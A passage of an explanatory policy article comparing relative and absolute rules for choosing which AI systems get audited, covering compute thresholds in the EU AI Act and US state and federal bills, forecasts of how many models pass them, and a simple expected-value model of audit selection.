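# Relative versus absolute standards for deciding which AI systems get audited

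## What are relative and absolute rules for choosing what to audit?

An AI audit is a close examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by someone independent of that organisation. Audits cost money and need scarce specialists, so a regulator that oversees many systems cannot audit them all and needs a rule for choosing. A relative rule selects systems by comparing them with one another, for example by taking the ten riskiest or the riskiest fifth. An absolute rule selects every system that passes a fixed threshold, however many there are.

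Relative and absolute rules can select different systems. Suppose a regulator oversees ten systems, A to J, and estimates their risk on a scale from 0 to 100 as 91, 84, 77, 72, 55, 48, 40, 33, 21 and 12, respectively. A relative rule, "audit the top fifth", selects A and B. An absolute rule, "audit everything that scores 70 or more", selects C and D as well. System C has the same risk under both rules, and the relative rule excludes it only because two other systems score higher.

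Both of these are selection rules, which decide who faces an audit. The systems or organisations a rule applies to are its field, and the number it uses to select them is the score. Here the score is estimated risk, but it could also be training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or, for a tax authority, reported income. An absolute rule compares the score with a threshold (70 in the example), while a relative rule compares it with the scores of a comparison group. Often that group is the whole field, but a regulator might rank chatbots only against chatbots and image generators only against image generators. A system could then rank first in its group with a score that would be ordinary in the whole field.

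Audit capacity, the number of audits that available staff and money allow in a given period, is small for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, puts the specialised safety-evaluation workforce at probably a few hundred full-time staff. Between 21 and 50 of them work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The proposal concludes that auditors could not immediately meet demand if every leading developer asked for the most demanding grade of audit. Assessors therefore already use an informal selection rule, choosing systems partly by expected risk and partly by how much they hope to learn from the work.

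Choosing which systems to audit is separate from choosing the standard auditors apply to them. A regulator could rank systems by risk, select the riskiest fifth, and check each against a fixed list of security requirements, which all of them might meet. It could also do the reverse, auditing every system above a fixed threshold but grading each developer against the best practice in the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* also distinguishes the standard from how much effort auditors put into checking whether it is met. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) rely on a similar separation when they argue for using training compute as a first filter. They want regulators to use it to find models that deserve a closer look, but have reservations about using it to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They think a developer should be free to drop its precautionary measures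 if closer testing shows that its model is safe.

### Where the distinction comes from

The two ideas come from educational testing. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each trainee's score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees. Testers call this norm-referenced measurement, and the earlier trainees are the norm group. The method suited the armed forces because, as the testing specialist James Popham explains in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), they had a limited number of openings and wanted the highest scorers to fill them. A regulator with limited audit capacity is in much the same position, except that it is looking for the worst cases.

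After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, a method of teaching in small steps with immediate feedback. Its practitioners revised their materials until nearly every student learned the content and scored close to full marks, so ranking the students made little sense. In a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, Glaser proposed comparing each student with a described body of skill instead, which he called criterion-referenced measurement. He wrote that such a measure shows a student's competence "independent of reference to the performance of others". Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces the term to a chapter that Glaser wrote with David Klaus in 1962.

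Popham illustrates the difference with a spelling test. A school teaches 250 difficult words over a year and tests its students on a representative sample. One student spells 90 per cent correctly. On a criterion-referenced interpretation, the student has probably mastered about 90 per cent of the 250 words. A norm-referenced interpretation compares the student with everyone else who took the test, and might put the same score at the 98th percentile or the 30th. Popham therefore insists that the two terms describe interpretations of scores, not the tests themselves. Likewise, a single estimate of risk can be used in a relative rule or an absolute one when choosing what to audit.

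By the end of the 1970s, most testing specialists had settled on using "criterion" to mean the body of skill that a test samples, which here is the 250 words. People often mistake it for the pass mark. A pass mark of 90 per cent is a decision that somebody makes afterwards, and a school can do without one. Glass blames the confusion on an accident of timing. In 1962 Robert Mager published a popular manual that told teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for every objective, and later writers, including Popham, merged Mager's minimum with Glaser's criterion. Glaser told Glass in 1976 that he had meant the word in its older technical sense, as the real behaviour that a test tries to capture, such as a cashier's speed and accuracy at the till.

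The mistake is partly excusable. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, points out that Glaser's 1963 article contains both ideas. Glaser wrote that the new measures "depend on an absolute standard of quality", and also that teachers need to specify minimum levels of performance. Popham now concedes that the article was ambiguous and that his own 1969 follow-up did not help.

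An absolute rule for choosing what to audit requires two decisions. Someone has to choose a score that means something by itself, such as the share of a set list of hacking tasks that a model can complete, and then decide how high a score is too high. The second decision is often less reliable than it looks. Glass describes an experiment in which eight judges set the pass mark for a national professional examination twice, using a different method each time. They decided that a minimally competent candidate should answer 69 per cent of the questions correctly under one method and 46 per cent under the other.

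Some fixed thresholds are derived from rankings. California once introduced an examination that let students over 16 leave high school early, and set the passing score at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. The passing score was a fixed number, but it was based on how other people had scored rather than on a judgement of what a school-leaver ought to know. Once such a score is fixed, everyone can pass or everyone can fail, which cannot happen if officials recalculate the percentile for each new group.

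*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies Glaser's distinction to AI models. Researchers often scale a model's abilities against a population of other models, but Romero and colleagues consider that population too volatile a reference point, given the pace of progress. They start instead from written descriptions of what each test question demands, across 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and then match the levels to the share of people who would answer correctly. On the simplest version of the scale, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the world's population would correctly answer a question between levels 2 and 3. The researchers estimate these shares, partly by asking language models to extrapolate from school tests and similar data. Still, the human population changes far more slowly than the population of AI models, so a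 level on such a scale should mean roughly the same thing next year.

### Three forms of relative rule

A relative rule can fix the number of audits, the percentage of the field, or the distance from the leader.

A regulator can rank AI systems and audit a fixed number from the top of the list. Glass notes that American civil-service examinations worked this way. Officials ranked the candidates and went down the list until they had filled the jobs. A fixed number suits a tight budget best, because the regulator can set it to match its audit capacity.

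Auditing a fixed percentage of systems, such as the top fifth, keeps the average chance of an audit constant, but the number of audits rises and falls with the size of the field.

With a fixed distance, the regulator selects every system whose score is within a set distance of the highest score. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, study a version they call a frontier-connected threshold, where the frontier is the most capable models at a given time. In their example, a regulator records the compute used in the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, applies extra requirements to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that amount. The distance can also be measured in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

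The three forms give different results when the number of systems grows. Suppose ten new systems join systems A to J, and the regulator is considering four rules. The number of audits then depends on how the new systems score.

| Selection rule | Original ten systems | Ten newcomers, all below 50 | Ten newcomers, all from 85 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two highest scores | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The top fifth | 2 | 4 | 4 |
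| Within 10 points of the leader | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 70 or more (absolute) | 4 | 4 | 14 |

When ten low-risk newcomers arrive, the fixed number keeps the same number of systems under audit, so the audited share of the field halves. The fixed percentage brings systems C and D under audit for the first time, although nothing about them has changed. The fixed distance sets its line relative to the top score, so it behaves like an absolute rule as long as that score stays the same. Under either rule, a large number of strong newcomers can overwhelm the auditors. But if A's developer releases a new version that scores 99, the fixed-distance line rises from 81 to 89 and system B drops out of the audit programme, even though it is no safer than before.

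A rule that covers models within a fixed distance of the frontier can cover a different number each year. In a database of notable AI models, Kumar and Manning find 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They expect a steadier yearly number from 2025 on, and they think regulators might welcome that. They add that whether a frontier-connected threshold is preferable depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. This is probably the most important question about any relative rule, because if danger begins at a certain level of ability, a system does not become harmless when a stronger one appears.

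*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a rule measuring distance from the frontier in time would cover very few systems if general capability scores stopped rising quickly, because last year's best score would be only slightly below this year's. The number would rise again if the leaders' rivals used the slowdown to catch up.

### The score and the line

The forms also require different kinds of scores. A fixed number or percentage requires only that the score rank systems correctly. A fixed distance requires that the size of the gaps between scores be meaningful, and an absolute rule requires that a score of 70 mean the same thing this year and next.

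Even ranking systems in the right order is hard. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that small differences in public rankings of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often do not show which agent is better. Changing how many attempts each agent gets, or how the scorers weigh the results, can change which one ranks higher. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that the order on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, also shifts substantially with the category of prompt, and sharply for mathematics and data processing. If a regulator audits the top two systems, the difference between second and third place determines whether a system is audited. An absolute rule has the same weakness for systems that score close to the threshold.

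A more basic problem is that the available scores mostly measure capability, and the most capable systems are not necessarily the most dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still do poorly on general benchmarks, and suggests separate thresholds for specific risks. Training compute is an even less direct measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk, and note that specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less of it than general-purpose models do. A compute threshold high enough to single out the largest general models would miss those tools, while one low enough to catch them would also cover a great many developers.

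A capability score also doesn't measure how careful the developer is. A strong model with good safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one with none. Several groups grade the safety policies that AI companies publish, but they have had little inside information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* found no explicit third-party assessment of any leading company's safety culture. A regulator that wanted to select the most careless developers would have very little basis for ranking them at present.

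A selection rule can produce false positives, which are audits of systems whose real risk did not justify the burden, and false negatives, which are dangerous systems left unaudited. Both are separate from any mistakes auditors make during the audit itself. Suppose thorough audits of all ten original systems would find serious danger in A, C and G. The top-fifth rule selects A and B, so it produces one false positive and misses two dangerous systems. The threshold of 70 produces two false positives, B and D, and misses only G. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches all three dangerous systems but requires seven audits, four of them unnecessary.

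Systems C and G go unaudited for different reasons. The regulator correctly scored C as high risk, but C fell outside the top fifth. A relative or absolute rule that selected more systems would solve that. G scored 40 because the estimate was wrong, so a more accurate score would be a better remedy than a broader rule.

Where to set the threshold depends on which error a regulator fears more. Heim and Koessler set out three positions, using 2024 figures. A threshold above the existing frontier, at 10^26 operations or more, would cover only the few future models with the least predictable abilities, and might miss risky models below it. A threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, would let governments verify what developers said about their current models. A threshold below the frontier, between 10^24 and 10^25, would leave a wide margin of safety but burden many developers whose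 models later proved harmless. By then, a US executive order had already set its threshold above the frontier, and the EU's AI Act had set its threshold at the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions could ease this trade-off. That would help with false positives such as B and D, but not with G, because an exemption can only release a system that the rule has already selected.

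## Which kind of rule do AI laws use today, and how many models does each catch?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use absolute rules that set a threshold in training compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, calls compute the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. Lawmakers mostly wanted these rules to single out the most advanced models, which is a relative aim. A fixed threshold serves that aim only while few models reach it, and the number of models above each of the two thresholds in use, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, is growing fast.

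Passing a threshold usually brings duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Of the three American states with such laws, only Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

### The EU's relative definition and absolute trigger

The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks) with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

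The definition is relative and names no particular skill, so a model could leave the class if a rival released something much better. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the class as models that are among the most advanced "at that point in time" or have an equivalent impact. The Q&A adds that membership may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to it.

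To apply the definition by itself, a regulator would need a way to compare models' capabilities and a cutoff for how close to the best a model must be to count as "most advanced". The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes a method for the comparison. It applies principal components analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many overlapping scores into a few numbers, to models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. This produces a general measure of capability, but someone would still have to choose the cutoff.

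Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The total includes compute for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, according to *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory notes. The recital calls the figure an "initial" threshold, and the Commission must keep it in line with the state of the art. A separate, much lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* puts it at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language.

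The compute threshold has the advantage that developers can apply it to themselves, because they plan large training runs and allocate the compute before they start. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's drafters therefore expected developers to know in advance that they would pass the threshold. A developer then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office.

The presumption can be wrong in both directions, and the Act has a remedy for each. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This would help with a system like G in the earlier example, but somebody would first have to notice it.

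The developer of a model above 10^25 can try to rebut the presumption, but commentators give different accounts of what it must show. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, says the developer must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, says the developer must show that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models.

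One of these tests is absolute and the other is relative, so their results diverge as the leading models improve. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2024 with 2 × 10^25 operations, and that the model could give real help to somebody making a biological weapon. By late 2026 it is well behind the leaders, so the relative test would exempt it from the extra requirements. The absolute test would not, because the model can still give the same help. The definition in Article 3(64) favours the relative reading. But Pinsent Masons quotes the Act as allowing a developer to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, which suggests that the drafters expected few successful rebuttals. If dozens of older or smaller models end up above 10^25, the choice of reading could affect how many models face the extra requirements as much as the threshold does.

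### Three American states

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

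The statute places stricter duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally.

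California uses two absolute thresholds, one of them for revenue, and only developers above both have the full set of duties. The revenue threshold measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train one of the strongest models in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

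The statute's opening findings show that the legislature was thinking in relative terms. It wanted to track the frontier and learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems, while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. In a later finding, it acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, but it left that problem to another law the state may then need. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

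On a plain reading, the law leaves out companies that only adapt an existing model. The compute total that makes something a frontier model includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, but the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves.

The New York State Senate's early text of the RAISE Act included a measure of "compute cost" based on average market prices for cloud computing. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the original law set a floor of $100 million in compute costs and a training threshold similar to California's. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, and adopted California's language.

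Removing the cost floor made the rule more purely absolute. A fixed sum of money buys more computing each year, so once $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would have started to rise by itself. Removing distilled models narrowed the law, because a distilled model can gain much of a larger model's ability with far less training compute.

Illinois copied California's two thresholds and added an audit requirement. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California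 nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois thresholds therefore determine who gets audited, and they are purely absolute. They select developers rather than individual models, so a company with ten frontier models still has one annual audit.

The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. They must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer sets much of the standard itself, because the main document the auditors examine is the framework it wrote. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the use of outside testers, but does not set how much risk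 is acceptable.

A developer that skips the audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the published report may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

### Who could carry out the Illinois audits?

Developers pay for their own audits, so the state's budget does not limit the number of audits, but the supply of auditors might. The Act requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* put the whole specialised workforce at probably a few hundred people, and many of them already spend their time testing models.

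The independence rules could reduce the pool of auditors further. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest. If the term includes an existing contract to test the developer's models, some of the most experienced groups could not audit the companies they know best. If it excludes such contracts, an auditor could audit one of its own main customers.

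The Act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards have long existed for company accounts, and an accountancy firm could use them to check whether a developer had published a document on time. They are less useful for judging whether a developer's tests would have found a dangerous ability, because that requires the scarce specialists.

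Illinois may have to compete for those specialists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. The early demand could help the profession grow before 2028, but it could also leave the few qualified groups fully booked.

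Because the rule selects companies, the number of audits should stay well below the number of frontier models. A few hundred specialists could probably staff a dozen audits of compliance with published frameworks, but if the forecasts discussed below are right, they could not closely examine every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as the state laws do, by a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. The bill sorts developers differently from the state laws.

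The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two tiers based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would need an annual independent audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A licensed verification organisation would also have to assess whether its framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

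The spending test partly closes the gap in California's law. A start-up might earn $20 million a year but have spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, California puts it in the lighter tier, while the July bill would require an audit.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. Selection errors would be more serious under such a system, because a false positive could delay a harmless product, whereas under the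 state laws it mostly causes paperwork.

A separate Senate draft describes its targets in relative terms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. The senators had not published a text by mid-September 2026. Unless the final bill adds a numerical threshold or a test, a developer just behind those three would have trouble telling whether the law applied to it.

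The choice of threshold became a public dispute in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of a piece that the investor David Sacks posted on X on 17 October, headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" Sacks attributed a draft bill then circulating in Congress to the AI company Anthropic. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but warned that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

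Sacks is right that a fixed threshold could "eventually" cover start-ups. A threshold of 10^25 does not cover a start-up that trains small models today, but it would cover the same company later if computing became cheap enough for ordinary companies to train at that scale. Model counts are rising, as he suggests. "Most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, at least for this decade, because forecasts put a few hundred models worldwide above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and a single company often trains several. A revenue or spending test would also exempt most small companies, whatever the compute threshold.

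### How many models pass each threshold?

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, four models in the database that Kumar and Manning use had passed it. A year later there were 24, and by April 2025 about 30. No model had reached 10^26 when President Biden adopted that figure in his October 2023 executive order. The first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

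Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025, starts from the total computing available for AI. In past data, training compute grew 6.3-fold a year, while another analyst's forecast for all AI computing implied 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning weighted the lower figure three times as heavily as the higher one, a choice they describe as subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models for customers, experiments and other uses.

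Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of the compute, and models in the next tenfold range down for about 9 per cent. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest training run would use between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values, each time filling the size ranges with models until the compute ran out. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 per cent of the results.

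| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models caught by the absolute thresholds grows by more each year, while the median for the relative rule in the last column stays between 14 and 16. The first two columns are running totals and the last counts only new releases, so comparing the 2028 figures directly, 165 against 15, makes the difference look elevenfold. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, against 15 under the relative rule. A regulator that examines each model once, at release,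 would therefore have about three times as much work under the absolute rule that year.

The count under the relative rule stays steady because of the forecast's assumptions. Let T be the year's total training compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest use 0.9T between them. Suppose the largest run uses 0.16T, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, and the average model in the group uses two-fifths as much, or 0.064T. The number of models is then 0.9T divided by 0.064T, or about 14. T cancels out, so the count is the same however fast total compute grows, but it does depend on the largest run's share. If the largest run used 0.08T and the other proportions stayed the same, the count would double to 28.

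In 2024, the largest recorded model was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, slightly smaller than the 2023 leader. Because no new model had pulled ahead, the median number of models within a factor of ten of the leader was 31, about twice the figure for later years. A relative rule can therefore also produce a sudden rise in auditing work when the largest models stop growing.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts all fell within its 90 per cent ranges. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and some of the ranges were very wide. For 2023, the range was 5 to 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

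Data from after the forecast's own data ended provide a better check. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the database, counted six new models above 10^25 in the two months before mid-April 2025. At that rate, which is based on only a short period, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median of 45 but within its range.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a projection a month later using a different method. It started with investment in the largest training run, then estimated the number and size of other models that would be released. Its median was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the start of 2027 is roughly similar, at 24. The forecasts for the start of 2028 are further apart, at about 80 for Epoch AI and 47 for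 Kumar and Manning.

Epoch AI also varied its assumptions about how much money flows into AI and how many companies share it. Across its scenarios for 2030, the number of models above 10^26 ranges from 61 to 528, and the number of new models that year with more than a tenth of the leader's compute ranges from 3 to 56. The relative rule covers far fewer models in every scenario, but its count is proportionally less certain because it depends on how many companies can afford to stay near the leader, which is hard to foresee.

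These projections are difficult to check against the actual number of models in late 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that "only a handful" of models are now above 10^26. If so, there are fewer models than either median projection, and perhaps fewer than Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 12 for the end of 2026. A phrase in a legal briefing is weak evidence, though, and public counts may be too low. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers now publish fewer details of their training, so outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute or leave it out.

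These figures only approximate the number of models each law covers. Both forecasts include only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, record-setting or historically important, so they miss some less prominent ones. They also include models that a given law would not cover, such as those sold only in China. And they count models, while the Illinois audits and the stricter Californian duties apply to companies. A forecast of the number of developers would be more useful for an audit regime like that of Illinois, and Epoch AI lists one as future work.

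### What a moving threshold leaves out

Heim and Koessler distinguish between thresholds above, at and below the frontier, but a fixed threshold passes through all three positions as the frontier advances. The 10^26 threshold was above the frontier until Grok 3 reached it in early 2025, and the EU's 10^25 threshold, which was at the frontier in 2024, is now below it. This changes the rule's purpose, because a threshold meant for a few unpredictable future models ends up covering many models.

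A regulator has to keep raising a compute threshold for it to stay near the frontier. Suppose the threshold is always a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that compute grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario. A model trained with the most compute at its release would fall below the threshold after about 18 months. One trained with a third as much would fall below it in less than ten months. Both models would be as capable as when they were released, and many more people may be using them by then.

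How much this matters depends on whether the rule applies once or continuously. Kumar and Manning's version applies only to new models, so a regulator could keep older ones under the requirements they had at release. The gap in coverage would then be among new models. For example, a company that trains a leading model with 10^26 operations in 2025 would need an audit. A company that uses the same amount in 2028, when the largest run is nearly 100 times bigger, would not, although better training methods would probably make its model the more capable of the two.

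There is a reasonable argument for exempting such models. The Commission notes in its questions and answers that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, and in some areas a model's danger does depend on what models others have. If defenders have already used a newer model to find and fix the flaws in their software, an older model that finds the same flaws is little use to an attacker. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A stronger model in a government laboratory does not offset the help a weaker one gives an attacker, unless somebody has used the stronger model's results to develop vaccines or detectors.

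Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, makes the fullest recent case for a definition that changes over time. She argues that the 10^26 threshold never had a strong technical basis and that, though meant for a handful of systems, it will soon catch a couple of hundred. She says this imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk and dilutes a regime meant for exceptional cases. She also worries that the threshold will miss dangerous models, which can now need much less training compute than before. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

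The proposal has two aims that can conflict. Maldonado wants a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, which would be an absolute rule using a better measure than compute. She also wants the category to stay focused on a "relatively small number" of models, which is a relative aim. For now, both aims may cover much the same models. But if fifty developers could each build a model able to help with a biological weapon, the first aim would cover all fifty models, while the second would require the government to leave most of them out.

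A moving definition also gives developers less certainty. California's law requires the officials who review its definitions to consider whether a developer can determine, before training begins, that the law will apply to it. Developers can easily determine this under a fixed compute threshold. If the threshold is tied to the largest run, they can do so only if the regulator announces it early and keeps it unchanged for long enough. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs last about 100 days, slightly longer than the three-month period in Kumar and Manning's example. A developer could therefore start training above the threshold and finish below it because the regulator raised it, or start below and finish above because the regulator lowered it.

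## What happens when every system is risky, or every system is safe?

Relative and absolute rules can select the same systems when a few systems are dangerous and many are harmless. They select different ones when risk rises or falls across the whole field. This could easily happen with AI, because developers use similar training methods and many products run on the same few models. One newly discovered weakness could affect most of the systems a regulator oversees.

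### Twenty systems and two rules

Suppose a regulator oversees 20 systems and knows the probability, p, that each has a serious flaw. An audit costs 1. If the system has a serious flaw, the audit finds it, the developer fixes it, and the public avoids a loss of 10. Otherwise, the audit achieves nothing. The expected net gain from an audit is 10p − 1, so an audit is worthwhile when p is above 0.10.

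The regulator is considering a relative rule, "audit the top 4", and an absolute rule, "audit every system with a p of at least 0.10". The table shows the expected net gain from each rule. In the mixed field, four systems have a p of 0.30 and the other 16 have a p of 0.02.

| Field | Top 4 | All at 0.10 or more | All at 0.10 or more, but staff for only 8 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
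| All 20 at 0.02 | −3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 at 0.30 | 8 | 40 | 16 |

In the mixed field, both rules select the same four systems, and each audit gains 2, for a total of 8. When every system is safe, the relative rule still requires four audits, which lose an average of 0.8 each. When every system is risky, the relative rule still gains 8, but auditing all 20 would gain 40.

The regulator might not notice the flaws it was missing, because its four audits would turn up 1.2 serious flaws in total, on average, in both the mixed field and the risky one. But the 16 unaudited systems contain, on average, a total of 0.32 serious flaws in the mixed field and 4.8 in the risky one.

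In the risky field, the absolute rule selects 20 systems, so a regulator with staff for eight audits still has to choose among them. Any eight will do in this example, because all 20 have the same p. In practice some would be riskier than others, and the rule doesn't rank them to show which to audit first.

A different relative rule audits every system whose p is within 0.05 of the highest. In the risky field, it selects all 20 systems and gains 40, as the absolute rule does. In the safe field, it also selects all 20 but loses 16.

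Whether a field counts as safe depends on the size of the possible loss. The break-even probability is the cost of an audit divided by the loss it averts, here 1/10. If a serious flaw would cost 100 instead of 10, the break-even probability falls to 0.01, and auditing all 20 systems with a p of 0.02 would gain 20. Doctors use similar reasoning when they decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that treatment is worthwhile at a lower probability when the disease is more severe, and at a higher one when the treatment is expensive, dangerous or scarce. Missed flaws also raise the break-even probability, which doubles to 0.20 in the original example if auditors catch only half of all serious flaws.

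### When the scores are wrong

We have assumed so far that the regulator knows the true probabilities. The relative rule looks much better if the regulator ranks the systems correctly but gets the scale of the probabilities wrong.

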